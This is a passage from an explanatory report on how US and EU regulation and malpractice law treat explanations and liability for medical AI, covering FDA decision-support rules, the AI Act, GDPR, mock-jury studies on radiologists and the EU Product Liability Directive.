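In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
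2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion concerns explanation. In its January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs in plain language, and describe the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show relevant facts and point out any missing or unexpected data. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may meet the criterion in another way.

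Most of this could go in a manual because it is the same for every patient. But the FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to their particular patient, as MYCIN's users could. A deep network can still qualify in principle. The guidance includes machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, and it applies regardless of how complex or secret the software is.

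One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how much detail it expects. A program reads a woman's medical record, including the report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and publishes a summary of its performance. The program still fails the fourth criterion because the clinician cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data and resembled the clinic's own patients, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

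Developers could use SHAP or LIME to produce a list of key variables, but the guidance does not recommend that they test whether the list is faithful to the model. It does suggest that some developers test whether clinicians can use the information. Such a test might show that clinicians do not understand a SHAP chart, but it would not show that the chart misrepresents the model.

The criterion also depends on what the developer intends, so a program can qualify without any evidence that clinicians check its reasons. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians often followed wrong advice that came with an explanation. In Holm's terms, the exemption resembles the Explanation View and device regulation resembles the Validation View. A developer who provides a good enough explanation can avoid the regulator's review, although the explanation may do little to protect patients from the model's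 mistakes.

### Urgent decisions and medical images

Two limits on the exemption reduce this risk. The first concerns time. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasons and automation bias increases when they have to act quickly. Several of its examples come in pairs that differ mainly in urgency:

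| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a type of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends a type of care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

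The programs on the left may each give a single answer. The FDA normally treats a single answer as a directive, which fails the third criterion, but it makes an exception where only one option is clinically appropriate.

The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth, with much the same result. The agency still has not defined "time-critical", so developers have to work from the examples.

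The limit is reasonable, given how briefly the busy pathologists mentioned earlier looked at explanations, but having time does not guarantee a careful review.

The second limit is that software which analyses a medical image always remains a device, even if the image is a photograph taken for non-medical reasons. A network that names the signs of melanoma gets no advantage over one that gives only a score. The rule therefore does nothing to encourage readable models for images, though it does prevent a manufacturer from using a convincing heatmap to escape review.

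A product that remains a device can still be sold. The manufacturer usually has to show the FDA that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, which depends mainly on its performance. The manufacturer generally does not have to explain individual outputs.

### Model cards for hospitals

A different federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Its final rule set new requirements for decision support in certified products (ONC, 2024). A developer that supplies a predictive tool with its record software must provide a standard description, often called a model card, covering details such as the tool's purpose, inputs, training data and test results. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to *HHS finalizes interoperability,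 algorithm transparency final rule* (Healthcare Finance News).

A model card can help a hospital decide whether to use a tool, though it doesn't explain why a particular patient got a high score. Hospitals that used the first Epic Sepsis Model could have learned from such a card that the company defined sepsis by billing codes, and could then have asked whether the published accuracy was meaningful.

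The requirement may not last. The agency published its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), on 29 December 2025 and accepted comments until 27 February 2026. The law firm Reed Smith wrote in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* that the rule would abolish the model cards, partly because nobody had shown that they were clinically useful. Drummond Group, in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*, advised developers to keep their existing cards while the proposal was pending.

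The agency's reason is weak because developers did not have to comply until January 2025, which left less than a year to collect evidence. Still, the continued use of Epic's first version suggests that a model card can help only if someone reads it and has the authority to act.

### Instructions and oversight under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and a medical system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers products that already fall under safety laws, including medical devices, if an independent body has to assess them. A lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) estimates that this covers most devices above the lowest of Europe's four risk classes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage.

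Article 13 covers what the manufacturer tells the hospital or clinic. The system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe its accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may become unsafe. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a manufacturer whose product has no such features could argue that this requirement does not apply.

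What the law requires depends on what "interpret" means. To interpret a melanoma score of 0.62, a doctor might need to know only that the cut-off is 0.50 and how many lesions with similar scores turn out to be melanomas. Manufacturers can meet that requirement today with good testing. On a stricter reading, the doctor would also need to know what in the photograph led to the score. That would require a faithful explanation, which current methods cannot guarantee for images.

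Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or override its advice. The article mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account.

Adding a heatmap would not show that clinicians can do these things. Jabbour's participants accepted a faulty model's advice even when heatmaps correctly revealed the fault. A reader study that includes wrong advice and measures how often clinicians reject it would provide better evidence. Training may also matter, but the EU has relaxed its general rule on AI training. Providers and users of AI now have to support their staff's understanding of it but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

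*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made that change and also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I.

Many products will not have to comply even then. If a manufacturer sold the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model unless it significantly changes the design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Regulators will probably have to decide when retraining a network counts as a significant change.

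The requirements for medical devices could also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit parts of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14. Eglovitch describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would move the AI requirements into the ordinary approval process for devices.

### A patient's right to an explanation

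The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a patient's right to an explanation. The right applies when a hospital or other user bases a decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the patient considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The patient can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

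A hospital might satisfy this right by stating what the software recommended, what information it used, and why the nurse agreed, without explaining how the model reached its output. That answer depends more on good records than on SHAP. However, *Recital 171*, which DATUREX reproduces, states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC, the European consumers' federation, likewise argues in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. A patient could hardly challenge a triage level after hearing only that a nurse had considered a computer's recommendation.

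The recital also says the right applies to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, a word the article doesn't use. A hospital could cite the word to argue that its nurses make the decisions and the software only advises them. But recitals only help courts interpret a law, so they can't add a condition that the article lacks.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not cover medical devices that are high-risk only because of Annex I. If a diagnostic network in such a device misreads a patient's scan or mole, the patient therefore has no claim under that article, no matter how much the doctor relied on the network.

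It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect in practice. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. However, the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk was postponed until 2 December 2027. Until then, a hospital could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The exception for older products may also protect the hospital after that date, because it covers organisations that use a system as well as the company that sells it.

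### Data protection and the credit score

Since 2018, Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations can use health data for such decisions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

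The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must include in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data to reach that result.

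Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed list of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company wanted to protect a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

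The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. When a score is calculated from a short list of facts, a company can produce one by changing a fact and rerunning the model. The words "actually applied" imply that an explanation has to describe the model's real behaviour, so a plausible account that failed the faithfulness tests described earlier should not satisfy the court.

The ruling may matter to doctors even though few clinical decisions are fully automated. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. So a hospital might not avoid the rule just by having a staff member confirm every score.

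### Two systems under these rules

Consider a network that scores photographs of moles, and software that recommends urgency levels in an emergency department.

| | Melanoma classifier | Emergency triage score |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from US device rules? | No, because it analyses an image | Probably not, because the decision is urgent |
| US model card? | Only if it comes with certified record software | Only if it comes with certified record software |
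| AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | From 2 August 2028 | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if it counts only as a medical device |
| Explanation for the patient under Article 86? | No | Yes if it is not a medical device, otherwise unclear |
| Explanation for the patient under the GDPR? | Only if no doctor really makes the decision | Only if nurses rely on the score heavily |

The FDA gives an example close to the melanoma classifier, a program that analyses an image of a lesion and the surrounding skin to decide whether the lesion is malignant. The program is a device both because it uses an image and because it gives a specific diagnosis. A program that used a dermatologist's written description and suggested several diagnoses could meet the first criterion, since the dermatologist would have interpreted the image.

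In Europe, Article 13 could help clinics even if it doesn't lead developers to provide heatmaps. The instructions for a new classifier would have to describe conditions that reduce its accuracy. If the classifier missed many more melanomas on ordinary close-up photographs than on dermatoscopic images, as one of the algorithms described earlier did, a clinic without dermatoscopes would need to know that before buying it.

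Suppose a model gives a woman's melanoma a score of 0.31 and her doctor decides not to remove it. She can use the GDPR to get a copy of her data, which should include the photograph and the score. She probably cannot demand the logic behind the score, because a doctor made the decision. She could have a right to it if the clinic automatically closed every case that scored below 0.50.

Even then, the clinic would struggle to answer her. Telling her that the score would have been higher if certain pixels had been darker would not help her. The clinic could use an image generator to show her a version of the mole that scores 0.60, but the image would not show which of the differences affected the score.

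Triage software like the system that Levin and colleagues describe scores patients using age, vital signs and the main complaint. The FDA does not usually count separate readings of vital signs as a pattern, so the software could meet the first criterion. However, the FDA classes a program as a device if it uses reported scan findings and other information from admission to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist centre, because that decision is time-critical. Deciding who waits in an emergency department seems no less urgent, so the triage software would probably be a device too, even with the written explanation that the nurse sees.

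In Europe, the rules for triage software depend on what it does. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives an example of an Annex III system that prioritises emergency patients without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. Levin's software estimates the chance that a patient will need intensive care or die, which looks very much like clinical assessment and would probably make it a medical device. Eglovitch quotes draft guidelines stating that triage systems will be high-risk under Annex I if they are medical devices and meet its conditions.

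If they are high-risk only on that basis, Article 86 has the odd effect of letting patients demand an explanation when a simple program sorts the queue, but not when a system predicts who will die. The text of the Act supports a reading that avoids this. Annex III includes emergency triage systems without excluding medical devices, and the Digital Omnibus provides that systems under both annexes follow the approval process for devices. A system could then use that process and still be "listed in Annex III", as Article 86 requires. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice may have to decide.

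If the right applies, current methods can provide a fairly good answer. Suppose a man with chest discomfort is placed at level 3, waits two hours and has a heart attack. The hospital could tell him that the software estimated a 2% chance of intensive care or death and a 35% chance of admission, that these estimates produced level 3, and that the nurse accepted it. It could also run the same version of the model again and tell him that a pulse of 118 instead of 96 would have put him at level 2. That statement is certainly true of the model, but it does not show that level 3 was medically reasonable.

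Under the GDPR, he would also have to show that the nurse relied heavily on the score. If nurses changed only ten of 1,000 recommended levels, it could be because they rarely thought for themselves or because the software was usually right. A record of the level each nurse chose before seeing the recommendation would help show which.

### Documents about a model and reasons for one result

Most of these rules require documents about the model, such as a model card or a set of instructions. These give information about groups, such as how many melanomas the network found among its test patients, but they can't explain why the woman's mole scored 0.31. A hospital needs the group information to decide whether to buy the tool, and an auditor can check it against patients' later diagnoses.

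An explanation of one result has the opposite limits. It might show that a pen mark lowered the woman's score, but not whether this happens to one patient in ten or one in 10,000. It is also harder to verify, because the original photograph and the model version that scored it may be gone by the time the patient complains.

Regulators should therefore not accept explanations and test results as substitutes for each other. If the manufacturer had tested its network mostly on pale skin and the woman's skin is dark, a heatmap highlighting her mole's border would not make up for the missing tests. Excellent results on thousands of similar patients would also not explain what had gone wrong in her own case. Somebody would have to investigate that result, and the law would have to require the clinic and the manufacturer to keep what an investigator would need.

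## Whom jurors and malpractice law hold responsible

Knowing why a network missed a melanoma does not settle whether the patient gets compensation or who pays it. Courts decide both questions mainly by asking whether people acted carefully enough (negligence law) and whether the product was defective (product liability law).

### What a patient has to prove

According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), a patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The woman whose melanoma scored 0.31 and was left in place can easily prove duty, because the doctor was treating her. Breach depends on the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful doctor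 would have done about the same mole. To prove causation, she has to show that removing the mole at the time would have spared her harm, which is difficult if the cancer had already spread.

In malpractice law, AI mainly complicates the standard of care. American courts have traditionally asked what doctors customarily do, though some now ask what a reasonable doctor would do (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Custom offers little guidance on when to follow an AI tool that few doctors use, but if most doctors come to use it, ignoring its advice may start to look careless.

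The clinician is usually the defendant because negligence law focuses on the decision the clinician made. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) notes that no federal statute divides responsibility when AI directly influences care. Hospitals can share the liability, but the law professor Brian Sheppard told AJMC that software companies typically have little exposure. According to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, courts in Britain and Ireland had also seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

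In 2024, 1.8% of doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA) had been sued in the past year, but 28.7% had been sued at some point, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year*. Most claims settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues point out that the verdict both sides expect still affects the settlement, so jurors' opinions matter even in cases that settle.

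### Missing what the AI found

There are too few real verdicts about medical AI to study, so researchers give invented cases to members of the public. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Each of 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer, and then answered whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. The researchers randomly varied what the case said about AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, from the accounts in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. (Xi and Shroff give the figures in the first two rows the other way round.)

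| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and only 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors were clearly harsher on a radiologist who missed an abnormality the AI had found than on one who worked without AI. If the AI had missed it too, their judgment did not reliably differ from the no-AI case, unless they learned how rarely the AI overlooks disease. Jurors who learned this may have reasoned that an abnormality must be hard to see if such a good program missed it.

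A fifth group of jurors read that the AI had found the abnormality but that half of its alarms are false, which made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. Bernstein told Brown University that people often assume AI gets everything right, and that learning about its errors corrects this assumption.

The correction may go too far, however. If half of the alarms are false, a patient flagged by the program still has an even chance of bleeding in the brain and needs a very careful second look, even though a 50% error rate sounds like a reason to ignore the program. Lawyers who present error rates in court will therefore need an expert to explain what those rates mean for the patient in question.

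### A reading before the AI's

The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), 282 people read a version of the brain case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding, and suffered permanent brain damage.

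In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without AI and then again with the AI's result, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, and 52.9% of jurors sided with the patient. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Carey's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* compares this with 56.3% when the radiologist used no AI. The new experiment had no such group, and 56.3% matches the 2025 figure. The comparison is still reasonable because 74.7% is close to the 72.9% among the earlier jurors in the equivalent case. Reading twice therefore seems to remove most or all of the penalty for overruling a correct AI.

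Carey suggests that jurors were punishing radiologists who appeared to rubber-stamp the AI, but these radiologists had rejected its finding. Jurors may have given credit for the extra effort or for forming an opinion independently. A version of the study in which the radiologist reads the scan twice and sees the AI's result both times would help separate these possibilities.

The second reading didn't help the patient, but negligence depends on how carefully the doctor acted, so the jurors' leniency makes some legal sense. It gives doctors another reason to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which Xu and colleagues recommended for accuracy. According to Carey, Virtual Radiologic, an American company that reads scans remotely, goes further and runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the AI's findings differ from the report, a second radiologist decides whether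 to send the case back.

A radiologist who reads each scan only once has a legal reason to go along with the AI. Jurors blamed the hypothetical radiologists no more when they agreed with the AI and it was wrong, but much more when they overruled it and it was right. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State for *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. The pressure to agree could also do some good, since clinicians in several of the experiments described earlier lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. But it doesn't help doctors tell good advice from bad, because they feel the same pressure in both cases.

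### Accepting or rejecting a treatment

Unlike reading a scan, choosing a treatment usually involves a standard option. Some legal scholars predicted that doctors would avoid unusual AI recommendations, since departing from standard care is risky in court. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with a hypothetical case of ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient.

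People rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing questions that checked whether they had understood the case, but the results held when they included everyone. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. The table arranges the average ratings by the dose that the patient received. (The paper prints one rating as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

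| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Five times higher | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Five times higher | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans in 2020, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. They therefore judged a doctor who rejected the AI's unusual dose and gave the standard one slightly more harshly than a doctor who accepted the unusual dose. In the later experiment, there was no meaningful difference between these two doctors in any of the three groups, so the legal scholars' prediction was wrong both times.

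Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication. The pattern is the same, but the AI's support was worth only 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier value. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people. Either way, the advantage of siding with the AI may be smaller than it appeared from the 2020 figures.

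German doctors were more forgiving than the public, and rated accepting either dose about equally. But they came from four university hospitals and may have less experience judging malpractice than court-appointed experts.

All these experiments used short written cases, without lawyers, witnesses or discussion among jurors. In every case, the patient had already been harmed. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits also has to consider how likely each choice is to cause harm, and Tobia and colleagues accept that this risk can outweigh any legal advantage of following the AI.

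### Explanations as evidence

No published mock-jury experiment appears to have varied whether the doctor saw an explanation, so the effect of explanations on liability is untested. They could plausibly raise or lower a doctor's liability.

An explanation can help a doctor document sound judgement. For example, an AI might flag a head scan for bleeding and draw a box around a bright spot. The radiologist might then write that the spot is a calcium deposit, which can look like fresh blood on CT. Even if this is wrong, the note shows that the radiologist considered the warning and had a medical reason for rejecting it. Without the box, the radiologist could have written only that they saw no bleeding.

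The same box could also ruin the radiologist's defence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody points out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, makes this worse. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. A saved box points out the abnormality and proves that the radiologist had the warning before the patient came to harm.

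How an explanation affects a case probably depends on whether it looked convincing and on what the doctor did:

| | Explanation looked medically sound | Explanation looked clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed wrong advice | Helps the doctor, who had an apparent reason to agree | Hurts the doctor, who overlooked a visible fault |
| Doctor rejected correct advice | Hurts the doctor, who ignored a reasoned warning | Helps the doctor, who had a reason to discount the advice |

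If jurors respond in this way, they will reward doctors who act on plausible explanations, even when those explanations are unfaithful to the model. A doctor who rejects a convincing but unfaithful explanation and turns out to be wrong would fare worse with jurors than a doctor who never saw the explanation.

The top right cell resembles the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians accepted false pneumonia scores even though the heatmaps highlighted bones. A patient's lawyer could show jurors such a heatmap and ask how anyone could have missed the fault. The doctor's lawyer could reply that many clinicians in the experiment missed it, which suggests that a reasonably careful doctor might miss it too.

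Researchers could test these predictions by adding an explanation to the brain bleed case. They could vary whether the explanation marks the bleed or an irrelevant area, and whether the radiologist records a reason for disagreeing. With about 140 people per group, as in the *Nature Health* study, they could expect to detect differences of around 17 percentage points.

### Moving blame away from doctors

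Some critics think doctors already carry too much of the blame. AJMC reports that the Johns Hopkins Carey Business School compares medicine with aviation, where pilots, systems and manufacturers share the fault when automation fails. The school suggests that health care could benefit from similar reform.

The argument is strong where the doctor could not have known about a fault. A manufacturer knows which images it trained the model on, and a hospital can track errors across thousands of patients, but a doctor sees one score at a time. But the mock-jury studies offer only limited support for the argument. Jurors decided whether the radiologist had met their duty, and could not assign part of the blame to the hospital or the manufacturer. The results therefore show that AI can increase the blame on a doctor, but they do not show that jurors would otherwise have placed that blame on someone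 else.

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, Axios). NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* describes two main parts of the policy. Doctors would not be liable for choosing not to use an AI tool or for declining its recommendation. If a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable instead of the doctor.

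A law protecting doctors who reject AI advice would counter the penalty that Bernstein and colleagues found and make it safer to reject bad recommendations. But a broad law could also protect a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan again. A narrower law could protect only doctors who recorded their own diagnosis first or gave a medical reason for disagreeing.

Liability for defective products doesn't cover every error, because a model can be wrong without being defective. If a classifier performs as advertised but misses a melanoma, and the doctor reasonably relied on it, the patient may have no claim against anyone.

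The AMA represents doctors and has an obvious interest in the outcome, but Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that an AMA brief gives doctors some responsibilities and developers and healthcare organisations others. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses make one party to a contract cover the other's losses, so a hospital can end up paying for a vendor's mistake.

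Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes a separate AMA framework for AI that carries out clinical tasks itself. It would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under this framework, an explanation that reveals a fault makes the doctor more accountable, because the doctor then has the knowledge to prevent harm. Hearing Review's *AMA adopts new policy for transparency in AI tools for medical care* reports that the AMA also wants clinical AI tools to explain their outputs. If they do, AMA members will have more information to act on and will be more accountable for how they use it.

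Pitts and Hennessy (2026) write in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that new California laws will make hospitals and clinics, not only developers, responsible for how AI behaves in patient care.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue manufacturers. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that ordinary European negligence rules require fault. Under the directive, manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and software expressly counts as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that drug and device companies that build AI into devices or patient apps count as manufacturers.

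The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what it presumes is likely.

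The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and give the example of a patient who, without the presumptions, would have to explain how an AI system works internally. A black box is therefore a legal risk for the company that sells it, so the company has a reason to keep test results and old versions of the model.

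A doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law. Claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on national negligence rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

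The presumptions can matter a great deal when a patient has to prove causation. Suppose the woman with the missed melanoma proves that a defect had cut the classifier's sensitivity from 81.6%, the lowest earlier figure for Moleanalyzer-Pro, to 63.2%, the Australian figure. (The real difference may have had other causes.) Out of 1,000 melanomas, a sound version would miss 184 and the defective version 368. If the defect only added misses, the sound version would also have missed half of those 368. On the statistics alone, there is therefore an even chance that the defect caused the miss in her case.

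Running her photograph through a corrected version of the model could show whether the defect caused the miss. It almost certainly did if the score rose from 0.31 to 0.70, and probably did not if the score stayed at 0.31. Under the directive, courts must also presume a causal link when a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, as a missed melanoma would be here. The manufacturer, rather than the patient, would then have to run the test or find other evidence that a sound version would have missed her melanoma too.
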